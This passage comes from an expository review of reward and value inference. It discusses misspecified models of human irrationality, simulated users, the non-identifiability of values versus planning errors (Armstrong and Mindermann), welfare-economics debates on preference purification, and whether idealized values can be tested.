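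The method's advantage in predicting behaviour carried over to people, but the evidence that it found their values is weaker. It inferred that the merging driver balances progress, comfort and safety, while the driver with the right of way cares more about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues say this fits their experience that drivers with the right of way leave safety to others. A competing method inferred that both drivers care mainly about safety and comfort, which is also plausible, and there is no record of the drivers' actual values to check either result against.

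### What a wrong planner costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) deliberately mismatched the agent and the method in *Human irrationality*. They used simulation partly because an experimenter can't assign a person a particular bias.

Chan and colleagues simulated eight biases by altering different parts of a perfect planner's calculation. An optimistic agent, for example, overrates the chance of good outcomes. The agents acted in 20 random worlds of ten states each, with 64 possible reward functions. They scored each method by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the method gives to the planted reward function, so a lower score is better.

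When the method was given the agent's exact bias and 30 observed steps, seven of the eight biases could, at some strength, make the reward function easier to infer than it was from a perfect planner. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

In a simulation of a driver merging into traffic, planning further ahead made the driver's values harder to infer. The designer gave the driver one of four reward functions. A driver that planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whichever reward function it had. A driver that planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared enough about speed, so its behaviour revealed something about its values.

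| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of recovered and planted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 |

Guessing evenly among four candidates gives a log loss of 1.386, so an observer learned almost nothing from the most far-sighted driver. A log loss of 0.690 is about what the observer would get by ruling out two candidates and guessing evenly between the other two. The last column comes from a separate method that estimates the rewards directly, where 1 is a perfect match in direction.

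Chan and colleagues then gave the biased agents' behaviour to a method that assumes every agent is Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10. This wrong assumption harmed inference far more than switching from one bias to another did when the method modelled each bias correctly. Sometimes the method's starting probabilities were more accurate than the ones it reached after using the behaviour. An even spread over 64 reward functions gives a log loss of about 4.2, which rises to 6.9 if the method ends up giving the planted reward function a probability of only 0.1 per cent.

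In one of their gridworlds, a myopic agent heads for a nearby reward because it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a distant one. A Boltzmann-rational agent would take that route only if the distant reward was not much better, so a method that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that it wasn't. Ignoring biases did less harm in the tests on twelve agents, but those tests mostly scored whether a method had found the best square, whereas log loss depends on the whole reward function.

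Chan and colleagues also found that an approximate model of the agent's bias may be enough. In many cases, a method that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a method that modelled myopia as steep discounting when the agent was planning a fixed number of steps ahead, and vice versa. But the method still needed a roughly correct model of the agent's bias. People have a mixture of biases, and as Chan and colleagues point out, some of these are still undiscovered.

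A method can also be wrong about which options the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because he never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes he saw both will infer that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

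In simulations, some of these mistakes made no difference on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the harmful and helpful errors cancel exactly if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options and the robot's set is as likely to be too small as too large. The errors were worst when the person and the robot each considered options that the other didn't, and only the robot considered the best one. In the extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set according to the person's true reward function, so the robot infers the opposite of what it should.

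They also simulated a person who considers only routes that end at a square labelled "goal", all of which cross lava. The person never thinks of a route that avoids the lava by not reaching the goal. The robot assumes the person considered that route and rejected it, so it learned a badly mistaken reward function. This kind of error is easy to overlook in planted-value tests, because a synthetic agent usually considers every option the designer has listed.

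Two other simplifications are common. First, a simulated agent's errors come from a random-number generator. According to Rawat and Rust, economists who study real choices often assume that behaviour looks random only because the person knows things that the observer doesn't. If so, what a method treats as noise may be a response to information missing from the data. Second, Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that earlier work on modelling people's mistakes assumes that their policies don't change over time, although people learn.

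### Do small errors in the model matter?

No model of people will ever be perfect, so *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. The paper proves one discouraging theorem and one encouraging one.

Let θ be the list of numbers that defines a reward function, with θ\* for the true list and θ̃ for the inferred one. Let π\* be the demonstrator's real policy and π̃ the policy that the method assumes. The theorems measure the distance between the two policies by their *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

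D(π\* ‖ π̃) = Σ π\*(a) log(π\*(a)/π̃(a))

where the sum runs over all actions a. It is zero when the policies are identical. If a driver turns left on 80 per cent of evenings and the model predicts 73 per cent, the divergence is about 0.013.

The discouraging theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any assumed policy, any set of observed actions and any ε > 0, however small, there is a possible demonstrator for whom

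D(π\* ‖ π̃) < ε in every state and for every θ

but

‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² > ½ sup ‖θ − θ′‖²

The right-hand side is half the largest squared distance between any two reward functions under consideration. So a model can describe the demonstrator's behavior almost exactly and still lead to a very large error about what the demonstrator wants. The theorem holds even if each observed action is the demonstrator's most probable one.

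Hong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). Higher values of θ favour higher numbers. If the observer sees the agent pick 0.9 and assumes Boltzmann rationality, the best estimate of θ is close to 1.

But suppose that when this agent's θ is below 0.001, it is a billion times more likely than the Boltzmann rule implies to pick a number within a tiny band around 0.9. The best explanation of a choice inside the band is then a θ close to 0. If the band is a trillionth wide, an agent with θ below 0.001 picks a number inside it only about once in 1,500 choices. Its divergence from the Boltzmann rule is again about 0.013, and a narrower band would make the divergence even smaller.

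Hong and colleagues acknowledge that no one would expect a person to have this quirk, because the proof places the demonstrator's oddities exactly on the actions that the observer happened to see.

Their encouraging theorem rules out such cases with an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Take the logarithm of the probability of any action and plot it against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola whose curvature is some constant c > 0. Then

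E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

The expectation on the left averages over the sets of observations the demonstrator might produce, and the one on the right averages over the states the demonstrator visits, with the true θ\*. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.013, the expected squared error is at most 0.052. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so work on better models of people should be useful.

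The assumption implies that if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues consider this natural, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if chocolate gets better. But they also give a simple navigation problem where the assumption fails.

Beth, the sophisticated agent who foresees temptation, is another exception. If the cafe is worth less than 17.5 to her, she walks down the main street to the donut shop. Between 17.5 and 30, she takes the six-step back street to the cafe. Above 30, she trusts herself to walk past the donuts, so she takes the main street to the cafe. Unless her choices are very noisy, the probability that she takes the main street falls and then rises as the value of the cafe increases, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. Psychologists and economists think real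 people have this bias too.

Even where the theorem applies, the limit may be too loose to be useful. For a demonstrator who misjudges how likely each outcome is, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2|A|R/(1 − γ)²

times the largest error in those probabilities, where |A| is the number of actions and R the largest reward. With five actions, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000.

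In all of Hong and colleagues' experiments, however, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally to the divergence. They used three gridworlds in which the demonstrator could head for a goal of unknown value or settle for a waypoint worth 1. They made the demonstrator underestimate the chance of slipping, or discount later rewards too steeply, and increased the bias step by step. They did the same in three versions of Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. There the method had to infer the position of the landing pad from a demonstrator that misjudged the effect of its engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

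For a test with human data, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate all ten. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers started with a method that assumed near-perfect play, then gradually mixed the human policy into that assumption. As the assumed policy approached the human one, the error about the landing pad shrank, with no sign of a sudden failure.

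This is the most direct evidence in the paper that the result carries over to people, but it has limits. The demonstrator was a program that imitated the pooled players, and the final model was that same program, so the error was bound to be small at the end. The only informative part is how smoothly the error fell. The unknown reward was also a single number, and the experimenters had set it as the goal of a game. People had agreed to pursue this planted value during the experiment, and the inference didn't have to deal with anything else they wanted.

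Villin and colleagues have a more favourable result for a narrower class of errors. If a slightly different reward function would fully explain the demonstrator's behaviour, the demonstrator's loss grows with the square of the difference, so halving the difference cuts the loss to a quarter. An error about β belongs to this class because it amounts to rescaling the rewards. A rational agent would walk as Alice did only if it preferred donuts to the cafe, so her mistake falls outside the class.

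### People and their simulated copies

Developers who adapt language models to individual users often test them on *simulated users*, which are usually language models that play people with assigned preferences. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such users with the people they were meant to represent. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which, then ranked them. One was an ordinary Llama model, one had further training on everyone's earlier ratings, one had that training and was also adjusted to the individual, and one received a written description of the person.

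GPT-4o then played the role of each participant in the same experiment. It was given the participant's demographic details, description of their own values and statement of how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

Averaged over all users, the models' popularity with simulated users closely tracked their popularity with people, with a correlation of 0.99 in the first version of the simulation and 0.98 in the second. But a high correlation is easier to get with only four models, and the version that used the real conversations ranked the top two in the wrong order.

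For individuals, the results were much worse. Kirk and colleagues measured how often the simulated user picked the person's favourite model and how well the two rankings agreed. They measured agreement with *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for opposite ones. As an upper limit, they used how well each person's ranking agreed with the ratings from 0 to 100 that the same person had given each conversation.

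| Source of the ranking | Person's favourite identified | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user, person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

A program that named the most popular model as everyone's favourite would have come close to the figure of 32.3 per cent, because that model won 31.8 per cent of the time when people chose a favourite after a single reply from each model. The overall ranking can be good even though the individual ones are poor, because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average.

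Some of the errors were unrelated to values. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the model in the first position best 44.9 per cent of the time and the one in the last position 7.2 per cent of the time, although the order was random. People's choices were close to even across positions. The simulated users also favoured stock topics such as universal basic income and remote work, while only the real participants brought up abortion or the war between Israel and the Palestinians.

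The simulated users also changed the behaviour of the models they were judging. The model tended to flatter more in its next reply when a human user became more flattering, but flattered less when a simulated user did.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and Kirk and colleagues call their prompting relatively naive, so newer simulators may do better. But the experiment shows that a developer who tests with simulated users could correctly identify which model people prefer overall and still wrongly conclude that a method has learned what a particular person prefers.

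### What stands in for the right answer

People's answers about their own preferences are often inconsistent, which limits how closely an inferred value can match them. Nearly a third of the time, the model that a participant ranked first was not the one they had rated highest moments before. Ratings agreed with the amount people said they would pay for each model in 72.3 per cent of cases. Agreement between people's stated preferences and their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first, was only about 30 to 39 per cent. General statements were more stable. When people were shown what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Researchers checking an inferred value against a person's "real" one therefore have to choose which of these measures to trust.

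Evans and colleagues used other people's judgements instead. They assumed that people are good at working out what others want in simple, everyday situations. They then ran three experiments to see whether human judges interpreted the walks around the restaurants as their model did.

In the first experiment, 120 judges saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They had already seen the agent go to the vegetarian cafe twice, and they knew that it had accurate information about the restaurants. They rated four explanations for the new walk on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk. Since the judges already had evidence that the agent preferred the cafe, this experiment mainly tested how they explained a departure from a known preference. The explanations came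 from a pilot study in which people had written their own, so the model's top explanation was tested against other plausible ones.

In the second experiment, judges saw no earlier walks and were not told that the agent was well informed. They wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth, and Evans and colleagues sorted these into categories. The judges and the model had the same top three explanations for each walk. Both rated a false belief, such as not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open, or a simple preference as more likely than time inconsistency.

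In the third, 50 judges saw the agent's three lunches, and 54 per cent inferred that it preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's probability of 0.59. The match is less close than it seems, because the margin of error is 7 points, so 54 per cent can't be distinguished from an even split. Also, the share of judges who chose the cafe doesn't measure how confident each judge was. If every judge had been 59 per cent confident that the agent preferred the cafe, and had to name one restaurant, all 50 would have named the cafe.

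Together, the experiments are good evidence that the model interprets behaviour much as people do. This counts against the simpler assumption, which many of the judges didn't make, that people most value whatever they choose most often. It also makes the model's conclusions easier for people to understand and accept. But the judges had no access to the agent's values either. They may agree because they share a correct understanding of temptation or a mistaken one. If there is no fact about which part of behaviour is error, their agreement may reflect only a common way of talking about behaviour.

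Evans and colleagues name alternatives to human judgement as one of two priorities for further work. Agents with planted values could at least be used to test how far human judges can be trusted. A designer could give agents known utilities and a variety of flawed planners, show people the resulting walks, and count how often they identify the planted preference. If they did badly, their judgements would be a poor standard for any method. Even if they did well, this would show only that they understand agents whose planners someone has written, and their judgements of real people would still need other support.

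## Who decides which part of an agent is its value and which part is error?

The designer assigned Alice a value of 18 for the cafe and 10 for the donut shop, and put her discounting in her planner. Putting it there classified the discounting as an error, and every score in the test depends on that classification. Nobody has made this classification for a real person, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behaviour alone can provide it.

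### Any values fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function. The pair is compatible with an observed policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π. They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the agent's complete policy, so it can predict what the agent will do in every state and would learn nothing more by watching longer.

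Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. This is true because p can be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Whether Alice values the cafe at 18 or at −18, or cares only about getting rained on, some planner turns that value into her walk to the donut shop.

Rescaling and shaping also leave the reward function ambiguous, but they never change which policy is best. Here the candidates include reward functions whose best policies are opposite. Observing the agent in a second environment, which helped Villin and colleagues, doesn't necessarily help here, because a planner that ignores its reward function can fit the behaviour in both environments.

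An assistant that can't learn the reward function might still look for a policy that is reasonably safe whatever the reward function is. Let the *regret* Reg(π, R) be the reward that policy π loses, under R, compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with a corrupted reward signal:

max Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′, R)

The maximum on the left is over all reward functions, and the one on the right is over all reward functions and all policies π′. So for any policy the assistant follows, there is a reward function under which that policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

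Comparing a reward function with its negative shows why. Suppose that under the reward function with the widest range, the best policy earns 10 and the worst earns −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. If the assistant's policy earns 4, its regret is 6. If the true reward function is instead the negative of that one, the same policy earns −4 when it could have earned 10, so its regret is 14. The two regrets add up to 20 for any policy, so one of them is at least 10.

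### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

These results are proved but unsurprising, because the observer assumed nothing about the planner. Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring simple explanations, and a planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. They give three degenerate planner-reward pairs compatible with any policy π.

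| Planner | Reward function | If Alice were like this |
|---|---|---|
| Returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | She would want nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for others | Everything she did would be what she most wanted |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for others | Everything she did would be what she least wanted |

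All three have short descriptions. Suppose the shortest program that describes Alice contains her utilities and her discounting. Running it produces her policy, and a few more lines of code can turn that policy into any pair in the table. A degenerate pair is therefore never much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

It is just as cheap to reverse an account of Alice, with negative utilities and a planner that seeks low numbers.

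Armstrong and Mindermann first call both claims "semi-formal", because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true account of Alice is a single character. They then make the claims provable by defining a "reasonable" language as one in which the conversions add at most c to the length, but how small c must be is a matter of intuition. They also conjecture that any account a sensible person would accept is more complex than the degenerate ones, but give only qualitative arguments for this.

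This conjecture matters because a preference for simplicity leads firmly to the wrong answer only if the sensible account is much longer than the degenerate ones. Under the usual form of that preference, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's probability. If the reversed Alice takes ten more bits to describe than the original, the original is about a thousand times as probable.

A full account of a person's values and errors has to state the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. American and Indian observers gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about which choices between gambles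 were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The account therefore contains information about whoever wrote it that the person's behaviour doesn't supply.

Even so, people often agree about one another's mistakes. Hardly anyone would conclude that a student who misses a deadline enjoys missing deadlines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, compare such assumptions to the labelled examples used in machine learning. One assumption they give is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing.

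Shared judgements could supply many such labels, but they help least in cases like Alice's. The people who judged the agent's three lunches were almost evenly divided.

### Two designers, one Alice

In a planted-value test, the designer supplies the normative assumption. Suppose the first designer builds Alice as before, with random errors. She then sets out for the cafe on about 62 per cent of days, and when she is beside the donut shop, she goes in about 98 per cent of the time.

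The second designer sees nothing wrong with Alice and gives her an ordinary Boltzmann-rational planner with β = 1 and no discounting. She values the cafe at 18, donuts at 22, and setting out for the cafe at an extra 0.5, because she enjoys having a healthy plan. Both routes pass the donut shop, so at the start only the extra 0.5 separates them, and she sets out for the cafe on 62 per cent of days. Beside the shop, donuts are worth 4 more than the cafe, and she goes in 98 per cent of the time. The earlier limit of 25 per cent for an agent that doesn't discount does not apply, because this Alice values having a healthy plan as well as the meals.

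No record of walks along this street can distinguish the two programs. Now give the record to two inference methods. One assumes that Alice is naive, with k = 1, and values only the meals. If c and d are the utilities of the cafe and the donuts, the two percentages imply

c/6 − d/4 = 0.5 and d − c/3 = 4

so c = 18 and d = 10. The other method assumes that she doesn't discount, and allows for a reward for setting out.

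| Method assumes | It infers | First designer's test | Second designer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounting | Cafe 18, donuts 10 | Pass | Fail |
| No discounting | Donuts worth 4 more than the cafe, setting out worth 0.5 | Fail | Pass |

Each method passes one test and fails the other on the same data. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) shows how much ambiguity remains in the reward function under several models of discounting, including hyperbolic discounting. This helps someone who has already chosen a model, but it doesn't determine whether discounting is a mistake.

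One might object that the designers could move the donut shop, since the first Alice's behaviour would change with the distances and the second's would not. This is a good objection to the second program as written. It assumes, as Shah and colleagues did, that the planner stays the same across tasks, and that assumption rules out many rival accounts.

But the second designer can rewrite the program so that the reward for choosing a place d steps away is its old utility, 18 or 10, divided by 1 + d, and Alice chooses by comparing these rewards without looking further ahead. With the same planner and reward rule on every map, she now always behaves like the first Alice, because the two programs do the same arithmetic. The first designer calls 18 and 10 her values and the division a bias, while the second calls the result of the division her value, on the view that Alice wants whatever appeals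 to her most at the moment.

A researcher could exclude the second account by requiring that values attach to meals and not to moments of choice. Most people would find this requirement reasonable, but Alice's behaviour doesn't imply it.

A simulation by Gorman and Armstrong contains the same ambiguity. Each simulated viewer has five numbers called preferences, for things like genre and storyline, and five called irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. Every video has ten matching numbers. The probability that the viewer watches a video to the end is

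exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between viewer and video on the preferences and Δ_p the distance on the irrationalities. A finished video benefits the viewer by 10 − 100Δ_R², so only the preferences count. When a recommender always picks the video that best fits the preferences, viewers finish about 46 per cent of its videos and gain about 3 points a day.

The two groups of numbers affect viewing in exactly the same way. If the designer swapped their labels, the viewers would watch just as before, but the same recommendations would now make them lose about 26 points a day.

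### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar difficulty from a practical direction. In what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*, a machine with unlimited computing power has a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable representation of a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers this problem wide open, and still very hard if the person makes simple decisions in a toy world.

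A machine can drive as well as an expert by copying the expert. To drive better, it must identify and leave out the expert's mistakes, which requires a model of those mistakes. Training for accurate prediction can't provide this model, because a perfectly accurate predictor reproduces the mistakes along with everything else. Christiano doubts that a model of human error would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly argues that a full account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

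Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour without assumptions is not enough to separate an agent's values from its errors, and they hope that adding a few simple assumptions will be enough. Christiano's conclusion is less absolute than their theorem. He asks whether anyone can state good enough assumptions. He thinks simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not in designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that as cognitive science progresses, researchers are more likely to find that the question was badly defined than to answer it.

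Some narrow tasks offer a place to start because their reward is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust give the example of a player serving in a game, who earns 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. With the reward fixed, an observer can learn more about what the player believes. They might learn a person's planner from many such tasks and then use it where the reward is unknown, much as the known-rewards method did with synthetic agents. This would work only if people made the same kinds of mistakes when choosing a career as when choosing a serve.

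The "known" reward is also an assumption, though often a safe one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player whose opponent has been betting very confidently. She calls, holding a hand that loses only to one unlikely pair of cards. She may want his money and call because her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he holds that pair. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but calling is rational under both.

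Looking inside the player could settle the matter. If her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from her opponent's manner and calls when that chance is below one half, she seems to want him to win. But this works only if the variables in the program mean what their names suggest. A programmer can choose misleading names, and a brain has no variable names.

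Another source of evidence is the way a person's values fit together. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out that people value many things as means to other things. In his example, Miriam values a vaccination because she believes it will make flu less likely. If flu is worth −10 to her, and she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 30 to 10 per cent, vaccination is worth 2 to her. An observer who knows how she feels about flu can predict her view of a vaccine that she has never considered.

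This counts against the degenerate pair in which Alice values every action for its own sake, because such values have no connections to one another, but it doesn't rule out reversal. If flu is worth +10 to Miriam, then vaccination is worth −2, so her values fit together as well as before, and with a reversed planner she still goes to the clinic. De Font-Reaulx mainly addresses a different problem, how to predict values that a person has never had occasion to show. His method assumes that people pursue their values sensibly, given their beliefs. That assumption excludes the reversed Miriam, but it has to be justified by something other than her behaviour.

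### The same dispute in welfare economics

Economists disagree about which parts of people's choices reflect their values and which are errors. They traditionally measured welfare by how far people got what they preferred, and inferred preferences from choices. Behavioural experiments made this difficult. In one, students who had been given a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of only $3.12. The experiment doesn't establish which price is the mistake, even though owning the mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly.

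Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticize the usual response, which they call *preference purification*, a term from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Economists who take this approach treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in such an agent.

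The first designer built Alice this way, with stable utilities and a discounting rule applied to them. A method that purifies her choices can recover the utilities 18 and 10 because they are in her program, but people may have no such numbers.

To test the idea of an inner agent, Infante and colleagues imagine a man, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. He will stop responding to the display only if reasoning can show that one of the foods is better for him, all things considered. If it can't, taking whichever is in front is not an error. Removing every mistake from Joe's reasoning may therefore leave no hidden preference between cake and fruit.

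Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, a customer who picks a more expensive one has presumably made a mistake, because an observer can rank the tariffs by cost without knowing the customer's feelings. They also accept that an adviser may need to make a client's choices consistent to use a particular model, provided the adviser doesn't claim to have discovered the client's real preferences.

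*The econ within or the econ above* tries to defend purification without assuming an inner agent. It treats purified preferences as those a person would have if their attitudes met certain standards of consistency, whatever psychological process produced them. This answers the complaint about psychology, but it doesn't settle the price of the mug, because someone could consistently value it at $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between.

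The economist Douglas Bernheim, who answered Sugden's later criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), also doubts that people have pre-existing "true preferences". He describes two economists, Norman and Norma, who agree on a model of choice. Every option x has two scores, u(x) and s(x), and people choose the option with the highest s among those whose u is above a threshold. Norman says that u measures how good an option is and s how noticeable it is, so people choose the most noticeable option that is good enough. Norma says the reverse, so people choose the best of the options they notice. They predict the same choices but disagree about what is good for the people choosing.

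Bernheim makes the same point about impatience. Many economists call a strong preference for the present a bias, and measure welfare by the patient judgements that people make in advance. One could equally hold that people are happiest living in the moment and think too much when they plan. He wonders whether economists hold the usual view because they are successful workaholics who believe everyone should be more like them.

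By his own definition, a choice is mistaken if the person misunderstood the options, given the information they had, and would have chosen differently had they understood. This definition doesn't mention true preferences. American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road know that the traffic comes from the right but fail to use what they know, so pulling one of them back from a bus doesn't override a preference.

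Some choices will still conflict after the economist has set such mistakes aside. In a framework that Bernheim developed with Antonio Rangel, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the price someone puts on an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is asked, the economist concludes only that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. Infante and colleagues call this criterion "rather unhelpful", while *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics* (2021) argues that the framework withstands Sugden's criticism.

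The criterion gives no ranking for Alice. She doesn't foresee that she will change her mind, but she knows what both places serve. She would usually choose the cafe if she could commit at the start, but she usually chooses donuts at the door of the shop. Both designers' tests would count the missing ranking as a failure, because the first designer takes her to prefer the cafe and the second takes her to prefer donuts.

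Even this cautious answer assumes that Alice cares about what she eats and not about where she is when she chooses. If a donut chosen at the door and a donut chosen at home were different things to her, her choices would not conflict. Bernheim accepts that an economist has to take a position on what people care about before comparing their choices.

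## Can anyone plant the answer to what an agent would want on reflection?

Alice's two designers disagree about what she values, but each can write numbers into her program and check a method's answer against them. Testing a method of idealization requires a record of what Alice would want on reflection, and it isn't obvious what anyone could write into a program to provide one.

### The argument

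The argument that nobody can plant such an answer goes as follows.

1. A test of a procedure needs a correct answer that someone has fixed without relying on that procedure.
2. A designer can give an agent a fixed objective, a process by which the agent revises its objectives, or neither.
3. If the objective is fixed, reflection has nothing to do. The correct output is the planted objective, and a test can check only whether the procedure finds it and leaves it alone.
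4. If the designer writes in a process of reflection, a test can check whether the procedure computes the result of that process. It can't check whether that process is the right one.
5. If the designer writes in neither, there is no recorded answer.
6. Therefore no planted answer can show that a procedure idealizes an agent correctly.

An agent with a fixed objective is the simplest case. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, with a slot in its program where the programmers have written that it should maximize paperclips. They can make Clippy smarter and better informed without changing the slot, and they know in advance that it will still want paperclips. But they know this from the slot itself, so they learn nothing new about Clippy's values by idealizing it. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of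 values, beliefs and habits, which idealization is meant to turn into something that could serve the same function.

A designer can also give an agent a fixed objective, leave it ignorant of relevant facts, as Fred was about the boxes, and check whether a procedure corrects for that ignorance. This test is useful, but it covers only how to achieve a goal that is already known, such as Fred's goal of getting the diamond.

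An agent with neither a fixed objective nor a prescribed way of reflecting is more like a person. A designer might get one by training a language model without considering how it should reflect. They could then let the model argue with itself for a month and record what it ends up wanting. But the result would depend on the designer's choice of method and duration, and there would be no special reason to judge other procedures by it. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes a related point about extrapolated volition. The criterion of correctness is still what humanity would want, so anyone who applies it has to solve the whole extrapolation problem.

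### Two arguments in two orders

The claim about planted processes is less obvious, because a designer who specifies how an agent reflects seems to have also specified what it will want afterward. An invented example shows the difficulty.

Clara has to leave her house to either her son or a charity. Her designer gives her a weight w between 0 and 1 for how much the charity matters to her, and sets it to 0.5 at the start. She chooses the charity if w is above 0.5 and her son if it is below. There are two arguments she hasn't heard. Argument A, about what the charity could do with the money, moves w halfway to 1. Argument B, about what she owes her son, moves w halfway to 0.

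| Order | Start | After one argument | After both | Who gets the house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Her son |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | The charity |

In both rows Clara begins with the same values and ends with the same information, so her choice differs only because she heard the arguments in a different order. Her starting weight w hardly matters. Hearing A and then B changes any w to (w + 1)/4, which is at most 0.5, while hearing B and then A changes it to w/4 + ½, which is at least 0.5.

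Longer reflection doesn't help. If Clara keeps considering the two arguments in turn, her weight eventually alternates between ⅔, just after she considers A, and ⅓, just after she considers B, so what she wants on reflection depends on when she stops.

Clara's designer could change the rule so that each argument multiplies or divides the odds, w/(1 − w), by 3. One argument would still take her from 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25, but the order would no longer matter, and the two arguments together would leave her at 0.5, undecided. The designer might defend the new rule by saying that the order of two arguments is no reason to prefer one heir to another, and most people would probably agree. But this is a view about how Clara ought to reflect, and it doesn't come from her original program, in which the order mattered.

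So one designer can record "her son" as the answer, another "the charity" and a third "undecided". Each can then check whether a procedure computes the answer they recorded. None of these checks shows which answer Clara would want on reflection.

This objection does not rule out testing value inference on Alice, even though her designers also disagreed about the right answer. The number 18 in her program enters into every comparison she makes, so a method that reports 18 has found something that was there, whatever one calls it. But neither 0.375 nor 0.625 is anywhere in Clara's program before she reflects. Each is what the program would produce under conditions that someone has to choose. A test of idealization therefore requires deciding which conditions count, as well as what counts as a value and what as an error.

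Whether people are like Clara is an empirical question. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that survey answers depend on the wording and order of the questions, and that people's preferences vary with whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. These effects are on quick answers and may fade when someone thinks for years. Carlsmith suspects that some won't. In his example, a man meets a woman who loves the Stoics and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to another state with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends, and his values change in ways they wouldn't have if he had met someone else.

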